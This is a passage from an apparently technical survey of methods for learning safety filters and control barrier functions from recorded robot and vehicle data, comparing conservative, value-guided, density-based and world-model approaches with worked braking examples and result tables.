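In Swimmer, the two other learned filters increased violations, so a filter trained offline can be less safe than no filter. The conservative version reduced violations in both tasks and lowered the average reward by only about 6% and 3%. In a two-dimensional navigation task with densely spaced recordings, it had no advantage over the CBF without the penalty, since neither had any collisions.

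A controller meets the benchmark's safety standard if it averages fewer than 20 unsafe steps per run, whereas a valid CBF would allow none. Even by this looser standard, one nominal controller remained unsafe with the conservative filter in both tasks. The choice of nominal controller mattered more than the filter. In Swimmer, an imitator trained only on safe runs had about 2 unsafe steps per run without a filter, while one trained on all the runs had about 19 with the conservative filter.

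The penalty also directly affects h only near recorded states. If a vehicle starts from a recorded state 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, it will be between 7.59 m and 7.61 m from the wall after a tenth of a second, whatever control is applied. The penalty lowers h there, but its value at 5 m depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Learning only from recorded controls

*V-OCBF*, short for value-guided offline control barrier function, takes the opposite approach. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, do not lower the value of unseen controls but avoid evaluating them during training. They need a margin m(x) like the one So and colleagues use, such as the distance to an obstacle. The ideal certificate satisfies

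h(x) = the smaller of m(x) and the highest h(x′) that any allowed control can reach,

where x′ is the next state. This definition replaces the given policy of So and colleagues with the best possible control. Finding the best control would mean evaluating unseen ones, so the training target uses the recorded next state instead:

target = (1 − γ) m(x) + γ · min(m(x), h(x′)).

Here γ is a discount just below 1, which again rules out a constant h. No model of the dynamics is needed, because the recording includes x′.

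V-OCBF trains the network with an *expectile loss*, which weights the squared error by τ when the target is above the network's output and by 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so h moves towards the best recorded outcome. With an ordinary squared error, the network would learn the average over the recorded drivers' actions.

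The vehicle example shows this effect, assuming one-second time steps and no discount. From 6 m and 4 m/s, a driver who brakes fully reaches 3 m and 2 m/s, where h = 2. A driver who holds speed reaches 2 m and 4 m/s, where h = −2. The correct value at the starting state is 2, but the learned value depends on how many of the recorded drivers braked.

| Drivers who braked | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
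|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| 10% | −1.6 | 0 | 1.67 |
| None | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A high τ can recover a good control that appears in only a small share of the records, but not one that is missing. It can also attribute a lucky outcome to the control. Suppose we replace the wall with a pedestrian who steps aside in 10% of the recordings, and every driver holds speed. The second row stays the same, so with τ = 0.99, h is still 1.67, which would classify driving at a pedestrian who usually stays put as safe.

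Tayal and colleagues found both effects. On a simulated car with deterministic dynamics, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.99 increased the share of safe runs from 96.5% to 98.3%. On three walking and running robots, whose recordings are not strictly deterministic, there were no violations at τ = 0.9, but some returned at 0.99 and the reward fell.

The car drives at constant speed and must steer around one obstacle. The last column of the table gives the share of all states from which the car can start safely. The obstacle takes up 3.1% of the state space, so this share can be at most 96.9%.

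| Method | Safe runs | Safe starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without a filter | 48.9% | 42.5% |
| Imitation and standard neural CBF | 92.5% | 81.9% |
| Imitation and in-distribution barrier function | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Imitation and conservative CBF | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| FISOR, a safe offline reinforcement-learning method | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Imitation and V-OCBF | 98.3% | 92.6% |

This test hardly involves distribution shift. Its 1,500 runs start at states drawn uniformly from the whole state space and use random steering, so they cover the states and controls that a filter might choose. The results show that the recursion makes better use of well-spread data than the alternatives do, but they do not show that it works with narrow data. The Safety Gymnasium tasks, which include Swimmer and Hopper, are a better test because their recordings come from a public dataset. Tayal and colleagues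 report that their method has the fewest violations there too, and say that the other neural CBFs deteriorate sharply. Tabbara and Sibai had found that their method clearly reduced violations in two of the same tasks. Each group trained its rivals' methods itself, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either ranking.

V-OCBF avoids unseen controls only during training. In use, the filter calculates dh/dt with a dynamics model learned from the same recordings, and its quadratic program can choose any allowed control, recorded or not. Keeping the learned model out of training still helps. With the learned model in the filter alone, the car was safe in 98.3% of runs, close to the 99.5% it achieved with the true dynamics. Training the certificate through the learned model as well lowered the figure to 94.6%.

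### What each method assumes

| | Dynamics | Information about safety | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | Known | Safe expert states and an artificial unsafe layer | A recorded state within ε of every state in the certified region |
| Yu and colleagues | Known for the robot, recorded for pedestrians | Labels for successful runs and collisions | Safe runs, failures and the moments before them |
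| Tabbara and Sibai | Learned, for training and filtering | Labels for safe and unsafe states | Runs of both kinds |
| Tayal and colleagues | Learned, for filtering only | A numerical margin for every state | Good controls at the states where they matter |

Only the first method has a proof that engineers can check on a finite dataset, and it has by far the strictest coverage requirement. The theorem behind V-OCBF assumes an exact h and exact derivatives, which a trained network does not provide.

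The methods also differ in whether they can identify doomed states. V-OCBF carries information backwards from the margin, so it can learn that the vehicle is doomed at 3 m and 4 m/s although its margin there is positive. Yu's method spreads labels backwards in a similar way. The conservative CBF takes its labels as given. Its penalty acts mainly on states that the recordings do not cover, so it does not correct the mistake if someone labels a doomed state "safe".

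### Does caution solve the problem?

The Swimmer results show that caution reduces false safety, but it can also block useful movement. In the camera task, a simple goal-seeking controller with the conservative filter collided in only 4% of runs but reached its goal in just 58%. In Swimmer, FISOR had almost no unsafe steps, but its reward was slightly negative, while an imitator with the conservative filter was nearly as safe and swam well. Tayal and colleagues criticise conservative CBFs for greatly underestimating the safe region. However, they measured a gap of less than two percentage points on the car, so the criticism doesn't hold for that task, though it may apply to others.

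Labelling more states unsafe can make a safety filter less safe. Tabbara and Sibai tried labelling every next state reached by a random control "unsafe". In Swimmer, unsafe steps rose from 30 per run without a filter to more than 130 with the filter trained on these labels. Safe and "unsafe" samples lay side by side, so the network could not learn a usable boundary between them. A mild penalty on these states worked better than labelling them unsafe, because recorded safe states could override the penalty.

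Penalising unseen controls can even discourage the manoeuvre that would prevent an accident. If the recorded drivers never braked hard, full braking is an unseen control, and the penalty lowers the value of the state it leads to. At run time, Yu's method discards every control that leads to an unfamiliar state. If none is left, it reports an error but has no procedure for stopping the robot safely.

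No training method can supply facts that the data do not contain. Suppose that no recorded driver braked harder than 1 m/s². The recordings would be identical whether the brakes can deliver at most 1 m/s² or 2 m/s², but at 4 m/s the vehicle needs 8 m to stop in the first case and 4 m in the second. A method that allows a closer approach than 8 m at that speed relies on an assumption about the brakes. Requiring 8 m is safe in both cases, but it is twice the distance needed if the brakes can deliver 2 m/s².

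Being cautious about unfamiliar states does not protect against a familiar state that has become dangerous. For example, a speed of 4 m/s at 6 m from the wall becomes dangerous when the road is wet. A certificate trained on dry-road data still classifies this state as safe because neither the position nor the speed is unusual.

### Adding demonstrations after training

Yu and colleagues include an optional last step of gathering more demonstrations and refining the certificate, but they do not measure how much this helps. Judging by their hardware failures, the next recordings should include the kinds of pedestrian movement missing from the first 40 minutes.

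If a person drives the robot during these extra runs, the new data cover the states people visit, which may again differ from those the filtered robot visits. If the filter is active and a person supervises, the robot visits the states it will meet in use, and the procedure becomes on-policy collection with only a few rounds.

A few well-chosen runs can be more informative than many more hours of ordinary driving. To find out whether the vehicle's brakes deliver 1 m/s² or 2 m/s², a test driver only has to brake fully once from 4 m/s, starting 12 m from the wall. The vehicle will stop after 8 m if the brakes deliver 1 m/s² and after 4 m if they deliver 2 m/s².

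## Where do the unsafe samples come from?

The full-braking test is safe because the vehicle has 12 m to stop. Unsafe samples are harder to collect. The certificate's loss requires states where h should be negative, and a controller that works well seldom reaches any. Data that match deployment perfectly may therefore contain almost no information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies.

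### Twenty unsafe states in 10,000

Suppose a batch of 10,000 recorded states contains 20 unsafe ones. The loss sums over the samples and uses a margin of 0.02, both as in GCBF+, and γ is 1 per second. A network that outputs 0.02 everywhere has no loss at the 9,980 safe states. It also meets the certificate condition everywhere, because its output never falls. The unsafe states add 0.04 each, so the total loss is 0.8. The network classifies 99.8% of the states correctly, but a filter that uses it never intervenes.

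The change-of-measure bound does not detect this problem, because it limits how often the condition fails, and a constant h never violates the condition. Once this h is in the filter, the nominal controller drives the vehicle into the wall, and the data no longer match the states the vehicle reaches in use.

The two standard corrections are reweighting and balanced sampling. *Reweighting* multiplies the loss at each unsafe state by 9,980/20 = 499, which gives both groups the same total weight. Taking a separate average for each group has the same effect. *Balanced sampling* uses 64 safe and 64 unsafe states in each training update. If an update instead draws 128 of the 10,000 states at random, it contains no unsafe state 77% of the time. With reweighting alone, unsafe states therefore have no effect on most updates, and the remaining updates lower h sharply.

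Neither correction adds information. The 20 unsafe states may be successive moments of a single collision, and they show only that h must be negative inside the wall. At 4 m/s, the true boundary is 4 m in front of the wall. Reweighting also magnifies labelling errors, since one safe state mislabelled "unsafe" counts as much as 499 correctly labelled safe ones.

New samples near the boundary are more useful and barely weaken the match with deployment, but they are hard to get. If a share λ of the training samples comes from near the boundary and the rest from the states met in use, the ratio C is at most 1/(1 − λ). With half of each, C is at most 2, so if the violation rate is 0.1% in training, it is at most 0.2% in use.

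### Working outwards from the current boundary

If a simulator can start from any state, the current certificate can guide where to sample. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* adds a penalty for the unsafe samples with the highest h, which are the worst errors on the dangerous side. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (2022) searches for violations, labels them safe or unsafe, and retrains on them. It also sometimes starts further training of the driving policy from states on the learned boundary, so that some runs begin close to danger.

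*Learning to Nudge* (2026), on robots that move through clutter, rechecks the labels of samples where h is close to zero. It simulates a few steps of the control that raises h most, then relabels the states according to the outcome. This can correct an "unsafe" label that comes from a weakly braking policy, if full braking would have stopped the vehicle in time. The method relies on the learned h to identify the safest control, so if h ranks the controls wrongly, the new labels can also be wrong.

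### Simulating a collision before it happens

A system that is already running can supply the starting states for such simulations. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, begin with a hand-written CBF that is valid but too cautious, and train a network to correct it. The filter with the corrected CBF controls the system during training, with these additions:

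1. Every few time steps, simulate the filtered system forward from its present state.
2. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, store the unsafe data and hand control of the system to a *model predictive controller*, which plans several steps ahead and includes the safety limits in its plan.
3. If the system is close to a limit, also simulate the nominal controller without a filter, which usually produces more unsafe states.

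The predictive controller needs too much computation for many real-time uses, so Dai and colleagues want to replace it with a filter after training.

The simulation has to run far enough ahead. For example, the vehicle with a learned boundary 3 m from the wall has a filter that waits until h = 0 to brake. In a simulation that starts 4 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the vehicle holds its speed for a quarter of a second, then brakes fully and hits the wall one second later. The starting point is the last moment at which the real vehicle can still stop, so a simulation that covers less than 1.25 seconds would show the collision only after it had become unavoidable.

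Dai and colleagues usually give the unsafe data a weight above 1, because rating an unsafe state as safe does far more harm than the reverse. When safe data outnumber unsafe data, they also penalise large corrections to the hand-written function. That function is already negative at unsafe states, and a small correction is less likely to make it positive there.

In their first experiment, a mass moves along a line with a speed limit of 3 m/s, and the hand-written CBF enforces 2 m/s. The learned boundary came close to 3 m/s except near the start and end of the path, where the mass never moved fast enough to produce samples near the limit. This is a small example of the conflict between matching deployment and covering the boundary. The experiment is a weak test of the simulated unsafe data, however, because those data had zero weight in the loss. The loss also required h to be at least the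 exact certificate, 3 minus the speed, at every safe state.

The second experiment, with a ball on a tilting beam and four state variables, did use the unsafe data, with a weight of 2. The filter kept the beam within its limits on angle and angular speed for several values of γ. Dai and colleagues show example motions but no version trained without the simulated unsafe data, so the experiment does not measure how much that data helped.

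### Searching inside a learned model

The method of Dai and colleagues needs an accurate model from the start. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, assume only a starting policy that is safe but achieves almost nothing. Their algorithm, CRABS, learns the dynamics, the certificate and a better policy together:

1. Run the current policy with some noise added to its controls. Use a noisy control only if the certificate predicts that the system will stay in the certified set, and otherwise use the policy's own control.
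2. Train several models of the dynamics, called an *ensemble*, on all the data so far.
3. Search the certified set for states from which some model predicts that the policy will leave it, and adjust h to remove these violations.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it certified, then return to step 1.

Training needs no real unsafe samples, because the unsafe set is given and built into the formula for h. Whatever the network outputs, h is positive at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state. The network only has to learn from which of the remaining states the system cannot avoid becoming unsafe, much as in Derajić's correction to the distance.

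The certified set can grow using data collected inside it, as the vehicle example shows. If the models' estimates of full braking range from 1 to 2 m/s², the worst case puts the boundary 8 m from the wall at a speed of 4 m/s. Braking harder within the certified set provides better data. Once the estimates narrow to between 1.8 and 2 m/s², the boundary moves to about 4.4 m from the wall, without the vehicle ever having been in danger.

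Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks with two to four state variables, each involving a pendulum or a cart carrying a pole. In three of them, a high reward requires operating close to the safety limit. CRABS had no safety violations during training in any of its four runs per task, while the other reinforcement-learning methods typically had hundreds. Two of those methods had received 40,000 steps of earlier data, including unsafe runs that were not counted in their violation totals. An ordinary algorithm that ignored safety achieved the highest reward in both cart tasks.

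Another test shows that doomed states matter here. Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a hand-written function that was positive only at safe states but did not ensure that the system could stay in them. This led to many violations and low rewards.

The zero is an experimental result rather than a proven one, since the guarantee requires the true next state to lie within the range that the models predict, and Luo and Ma only approximate this range. They use the models' average predictions, which they describe as a heuristic. The search for violations follows gradients with random steps, so it can miss some that a formal verifier would find. Luo and Ma also expect systems with more state variables to need far more data before the models can predict long runs.

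### Inferring danger from what experts avoid

Sometimes nobody can specify the unsafe set. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give tailgating as an example. They assume known dynamics, safe demonstrations, and a *reference controller* that pursues the same goal as the expert but ignores safety. If the reference controller would pass through a state but the expert never does, the state is probably unsafe.

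Suppose the reference controller holds 4 m/s and the expert starts to brake 5 m from the wall. States at that speed and less than 5 m from the wall occur only in simulations of the reference controller. The method labels them all unsafe, even though the vehicle could still stop from those between 4 m and 5 m away. An expert who deviates from the reference controller earlier than necessary therefore produces a more cautious certificate.

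The full procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate the reference controller, corrected so that it avoids the states currently classified as unsafe.
2. Train a classifier, called the *constraint function*, to output 1 at the simulated states and −1 at the expert's states.
3. Repeat the first two steps until the constraint function settles.
4. Simulate the reference controller without any correction, label these states with the constraint function, and train the CBF on them.

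Yang and Sibai compared their labels with the true ones on the same kind of simulated runs. They also tested the method of Lindemann and colleagues, which treats states at the edge of the expert data as unsafe. Each entry gives the share of runs with a collision, then the share that reached the goal.

| Task | Edge of expert data | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with directly controlled velocity | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
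| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but clearly worse for the drone, which has six state variables. Part of this gap arose because Yang and Sibai, to save time, corrected the reference controller by trying a grid of controls and trained the CBF only at the end. When they trained a CBF in every round instead, the drone's collision rate fell to 9.3%.

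### Reference runs or runs of the learned policies?

Step 4 departs from on-policy collection, because its samples come from a controller that nobody would deploy without a filter. The states from step 1 could be used instead. The last round alone would include few unsafe states, since the corrected controller avoids them by then, so Yang and Sibai pooled the states from all the rounds. They compared these with the step 4 samples on the robot with directly controlled velocity.

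| Source of the CBF's training data | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controller | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 80.60 ± 4.41% |
| Learned policies, pooled over all rounds | 2.20 ± 1.17% | 78.60 ± 3.50% |

The reference data gave the better certificate on both measures, although the difference in success is smaller than the reported spread. Yang and Sibai suggest that the constraint function was inaccurate in the early rounds, so the pooled data include states unlike those the robot meets in use. That may be right, but the reference runs also include states that the filtered robot should never visit, such as those inside the obstacle. A better mix of safe and unsafe states could explain the result equally well. Training a third CBF on reference runs plus runs from the last round would help distinguish the two explanations.

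This test provides little evidence about other systems. The robot has two state variables and can stop instantly, so it has no doomed states outside the obstacle. The starts and goals lie on roughly opposite sides of the obstacle, so the reference controller drives straight through it and yields plenty of unsafe samples. A reference controller that usually avoided the obstacle would yield few, even over many runs. The same reference controller also drives the robot in the final test, so its runs cover the approaches that the filter has to handle. A different nominal controller could approach the obstacle from directions those runs don't cover. The result is good evidence that on-policy data are not always best, but it does not establish a general ranking.

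### Querying a filter at synthetic states

A filter that prevents every collision during training also keeps near-collisions out of the data. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) deal with this problem for teams of robots in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They write their barrier functions by hand and train a policy rather than a certificate. The policy has to avoid collisions after they remove the filter.

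Each training update uses 256 states of the whole team. Of these, 40% are synthetic, with robots placed within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. Another 30% come from recorded runs, and the last 30% are recorded states with random changes. The filter calculates a safe control for each state, and the policy learns to imitate that control. No robot carries out these controls, whereas DAgger has to run the learner to find states for the expert to label.

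The table gives the share of simulated runs that had a collision, for methods trained with three robots. The first method learns only from the controls the robots carried out, and the second is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Executed controls only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Executed controls and filter queries | 0% | 7.0% |
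| Standard algorithm only | 98.3% | 100% |
| Standard algorithm and filter queries | 0% | 13.0% |
| Filter queries only | 0% | 2.0% |

The queries made a large difference, especially in crowds that never appeared in the training runs. But the comparison removes all three kinds of query at once, so it does not show how much the synthetic near-collisions contributed on their own. Policies trained this way also flew three or five small drones without a filter, and 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. In the other flight, the policy steered two drones into each other in a narrow gap.

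Gadipudi and colleagues also checked whether their synthetic query states covered the states the robots met in use. For robots with directly controlled velocity, they divided the average squared violation of the filter's constraints in use by the average over the query states. The ratio was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls, because the query states concentrate on difficult situations. It reached 8 for pairs of robots, so the query states represented encounters between robots less well.

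Training a certificate on synthetic states is simpler in one respect, since the certificate condition can be evaluated there without a filter if the dynamics are known. Labeling them is harder because, when the robots control their acceleration, no allowed control can prevent a collision from some of these states, and even the filter's best answer violates its constraints. The certificate needs an "unsafe" label at such states, but a collision check would not supply it because the robots have not yet collided.

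### Errors that no real data can correct

All four methods use a model or a formula instead of real experience of danger. Recordings will reveal the model's errors about ordinary driving, but they cannot reveal its errors about the last moments before a collision, because each method was designed to keep the system away from those moments.

Suppose the vehicle's model assumes the brakes can deliver 2 m/s², but they actually deliver at most 1.5 m/s². If every real run has braked at 1 m/s² or less, the model still fits all the data. At 4 m/s, the model places the safety boundary 4 m from the wall, but the true boundary is 5.3 m away. A simulated vehicle that brakes fully from 4.5 m stops in time, so the state receives a "safe" label, while the real vehicle would hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s. A predictive controller that uses the same model offers no protection, since it would also calculate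 that 4.5 m is enough.

Learned models can make stranger errors. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change, on images of a simulated car. There were two forbidden regions, and the car never entered one of them in the training data. When they used the model to simulate a drive into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside. A certificate trained on such simulated runs would get "safe" labels for states that should be labeled "unsafe".

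Seo and colleagues respond by treating a prediction as a failure when an ensemble of models disagrees about it, so that missing data leads to caution. But models trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low across the state space, and the filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle. CRABS also relies on an ensemble, so an error that all its models share could put unsafe states inside the certified set.

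Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next observation and make the filter more cautious as the error grows. In their example, this worked because the errors appeared as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, while it could still turn away. The vehicle with weak brakes would get no such warning, because its model is accurate until the first hard braking, and by then it may be too late.

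The full-braking test works for the brakes because the wall does not affect how the vehicle slows down. No such test is possible when the failure itself changes the dynamics, as when a robot tips over or a stack of blocks collapses. Seo and colleagues also tested their filter on Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower. A fallen tower does little harm, so recordings can include some collapses, but most of the ways a tower can fall will still be missing.

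## How can a system be kept near its training data?

When the data omit most of the ways a Jenga tower can fall, one remedy is to restrict the robot to movements the data do cover. This is the opposite of on-policy collection, which gathers new data wherever the controller goes. Robey and colleagues do something similar by surrounding their demonstrations with an artificial layer of unsafe states, but their method needs densely spaced recordings, which limits it to systems with few state variables. Later methods train a network to measure how similar a state is to the training data, and some work directly from camera images.

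### Why checking the next step is not enough

A *density model* is a network that estimates how common each state-control pair is in the training data. The simplest filter allows a control only if the pair's density is at least a threshold c.

In the example of the vehicle heading for the wall, suppose each time step lasts one second and the data come from two groups of drivers. The first group brakes at 1 m/s² from 10 m away and stops 2 m from the wall. The second, larger group holds a speed of 4 m/s, and its recordings end when the vehicle is 6 m from the wall.

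| State | Control | Share of the data | Lowest share from here on, with the best later controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, 4 m/s | Hold speed | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 m, 4 m/s | Brake at 1 m/s² | 5% | 5% |
| 6.5 m, 3 m/s | Brake at 1 m/s² | 5% | 5% |
| 6 m, 4 m/s | Any | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |

With c at 2%, the filter lets the vehicle keep its speed when it is 10 m from the wall. One second later the vehicle is 6 m from the wall, and no control passes the test. Kang (2022) calls such states "irrecoverable" in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*. Her example is a drone that flies straight towards a tree because each next step is clear of obstacles, until it can no longer turn in time.

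Planning further ahead only delays the problem. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any planning horizon of H steps, there are data that make the planner fail, even if it has the exact dynamics and density. In its example, a player moves along a line of whole numbers. The recorded runs either go left and stop at an end point, or go right for H steps and finish with one random move. The planner is rewarded for moving right, and at the start its H-step plan contains only common moves. After the first step, the data contain only further moves to the right, so the planner can't turn back without leaving the data. It ends at a position where every possible move is rare.

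### A density that accounts for the future

A *Lyapunov density model* (LDM) supplies the last column of the table. Let P(x, u) be the density of state x with control u, and x′ the next state. Then

D(x, u) = the smaller of P(x, u) and the highest D(x′, u′) that any allowed control u′ can reach.

Kang and colleagues work with the negative logarithm of D, which reverses the order of the values but leaves the reasoning unchanged. To compute D, they first set it equal to P everywhere, then apply the rule repeatedly. In the example, the first application lowers the value of holding speed at 10 m from 20% to 0.1%, because no control at 6 m has a share above 0.1%. Each further application accounts for one more future step. V-OCBF uses the same recursion but replaces the LDM's density with the distance to an obstacle.

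The guarantee follows from the rule. If D(x, u) is at least c, then P(x, u) is at least c, and at the next state some control again has a D of at least c. The same argument applies at each later state, so the system can stay at or above the threshold forever. The filter accepts the largest set of state-control pairs with this property, so it restricts the nominal controller no more than necessary. With the 2% threshold, the filter now allows only braking at 10 m.

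How much of the data remains usable depends on how the controls were chosen during recording. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system of two state variables that spirals outwards when left alone. With random controls close to zero, which are too weak to hold the system in place, only a small region around the centre remains usable at a high density threshold. Most of the dense region remains usable when the data come from a noisy stabilising controller. Recordings for this purpose should therefore include examples of the system staying within a region or coming to rest, and not just passing through.

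The guarantee assumes an exact density and exact dynamics. For learned ones, Kang and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which gets worse over time if training discounts the distant future. With a discount of 0.99 per step and a threshold of 1%, the bound guarantees a density of only about 0.0003% after 100 steps, even if the learning error is zero. Without a discount, the bound stays constant, but the proof then assumes that the density model and the LDM nearly agree once the system has run for long enough. Kang also points out that an LDM is itself learned, so distribution shift can degrade the component meant to prevent it.

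### What the density experiments measured

Kang and colleagues tested the LDM on a simulated one-legged hopper with 12 state variables, a lunar lander with eight, and an insulin-dosing task with two. A planner with a learned dynamics model sampled between 1,024 and 8,000 random control choices and took the best one that passed the filter. With a loose threshold, the hopper often fell over because the planner exploited errors in the dynamics model. With a very strict threshold, it stayed close to the data but stood still. An intermediate threshold let it hop to its target.

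With the best threshold for each method, the LDM had a higher median reward on all three tasks than a plain density model, disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models, or no filter. But the planner planned only one step ahead in every task, so the experiments do not show how much of the LDM's advantage over the density model would remain with longer plans.

When preparing the data for the LDM, Kang and colleagues also assigned a very low density by hand to the points where a hopper or lander run had ended early, usually in a failure. The plain density filter apparently did not get the same correction, so part of the LDM's advantage on those two tasks may come from information about failures rather than from looking ahead.

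### Contrasting samples from safe demonstrations

Training on safe demonstrations alone leaves a certificate without any states at which h should be negative. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, generate such states from the demonstrations themselves:

1. Train an imitation model that estimates how likely each control is at a recorded state.
2. At each recorded state, draw random controls and keep those that the model rates as unlikely.
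3. Simulate each of these controls for one time step, and label the resulting state "unsafe".
4. Train h to be positive at the recorded states and negative at the generated ones, and to meet the certificate condition under every recorded control.

The condition in step 4 limits how fast h can fall along a recorded run, so h reflects where the system is heading, which a density model does not. The demonstrations must contain no states from which failure is unavoidable, since the method treats every state in them as safe.

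The generated labels mark unfamiliar states as unsafe, even when they aren't dangerous. Suppose every recorded driver at 10 m and 4 m/s brakes at 1 m/s². After a tenth of a second, full throttle leads to 9.59 m and 4.2 m/s, and full braking leads to 9.61 m and 3.8 m/s. The method labels both states unsafe, although the second is safer than the state the drivers reached in that time.

For camera images, Castañeda and colleagues train a network that compresses each image to a few numbers, together with a dynamics model for those numbers. The control enters this model linearly, so the filter is still a quadratic program, and one complete calculation takes less than 5 milliseconds.

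They tested the filter in two simulations. In the first, a robot seen from above had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle. The data were 5,000 two-second runs with random controls and no collisions. In the second, a car with a forward-facing camera drove around a square corridor, and the data were 450 five-second clips recorded by a person. The robot's nominal controller headed straight for the goal, and the car's drove straight ahead. Intervention in the table is the total squared change that the filter made to the commands.

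| Filter | Room, time in collision | Room, intervention | Corridor, time in collision | Corridor, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Likelihood of the control, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble disagreement, strictest threshold | 43.9% | 150 | 78.7% | 29 |

The barrier function had the fewest collisions and changed the commands far less than the likelihood filter did, even though the likelihood filter received the true state instead of images.

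The ensemble's poor result may be due more to its fallback than to the ensemble itself. Both alternatives tried 200 random controls at each step and, if none passed, applied the nominal command unchanged. In the corridor, the ensemble filter intervened less with its strictest threshold than with its loosest, which scored 209. This would be expected if usually no control passed the strict test and the car followed the nominal command.

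The training enforces the conditions only at sampled points, so Castañeda and colleagues claim no guarantee that the system will stay near its data. The method can also fail badly on other systems. In Tabbara and Sibai's Swimmer experiments, this kind of filter more than tripled the number of unsafe steps.

### Staying where a world model is reliable

Seo and colleagues apply the same idea to the compressed internal state of a world model. Their filter, UNISafe, adds the uncertainty of each prediction to the state as an extra variable and counts the prediction as a failure if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

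The filter needs to measure uncertainty due to missing knowledge separately from randomness in the world. If two networks both predict that a block will shift by somewhere between 0 and 2 cm, their predictions agree, and the spread reflects randomness in the outcome. If one predicts exactly 0 cm and the other exactly 2 cm, their predictions disagree, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. UNISafe therefore measures disagreement by taking the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction, a measure of how spread out it is, and subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions.

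Seo and colleagues set the threshold using recordings kept out of training, choosing a value that most transitions in most of these recordings stay below. This calibration, called *conformal prediction*, limits false alarms on new runs from the same distribution. It does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions go undetected, and the threshold, unlike an adaptive one, stays fixed during use.

The certificate then combines both kinds of failure, and its margin is the smaller of two numbers, one for failures in the data and one for how far the uncertainty is below its threshold. The usual recursion carries low values back to earlier states, so the filter acts before an uncertain transition becomes unavoidable.

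In one test by Seo and colleagues with a simulated car, none of the 1,000 training runs entered the forbidden region. The filter classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones correctly. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it classified only 43% of the unsafe states correctly.

A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data were 3,000 runs of the nominal controller, including failures. Each version of the filter was tested in 1,000 runs.

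| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar transitions only, trained on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Both, using disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Both, using a measure that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Combining the two kinds of failure clearly helped. The version in the last row failed slightly less often than the disagreement-based version, which Seo and colleagues say had the lowest failure rate. It did so by leaving more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Two filters with conservative training losses failed in 33% and 41% of runs.

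UNISafe was tested on a real Jenga tower by replaying 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse. Fewer replays ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with a filter that covered only known failures.

### Risk and uncertainty from a single network

An ensemble has to run several networks for every decision. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) instead trains one network, a *safety critic*, to estimate both the risk of a future safety violation and its own uncertainty about that risk. It uses the critic while a robot learns a task by trial and error.

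For each state and control, the network outputs a risk estimate and three further numbers, ν, α and β. The first acts roughly like a count of the observations that support the estimate. The uncertainty is

β / (ν(α − 1)).

With β = 1 and α = 2, the uncertainty is 0.1 when ν is 10 and 1 when ν is 1. The loss penalises a high ν wherever the risk estimate is wrong. On a task where the robot inserts a USB plug, a recovery policy takes over if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45.

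Shithil and Liu first tested how well the critic distinguishes safe runs from unsafe ones. In the shifted conditions, the simulated tasks had a different appearance or layout, and the real USB task had added distracting objects and different cable positions. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of unsafe runs classified correctly and the share of safe runs classified correctly.

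| Task | Balanced accuracy, familiar conditions | Balanced accuracy, shifted conditions | Unsafe runs detected, familiar conditions | Unsafe runs detected, shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a block (simulated) | 93% | 80% | 92% | 73% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 75% | 65% | 66% | 48% |
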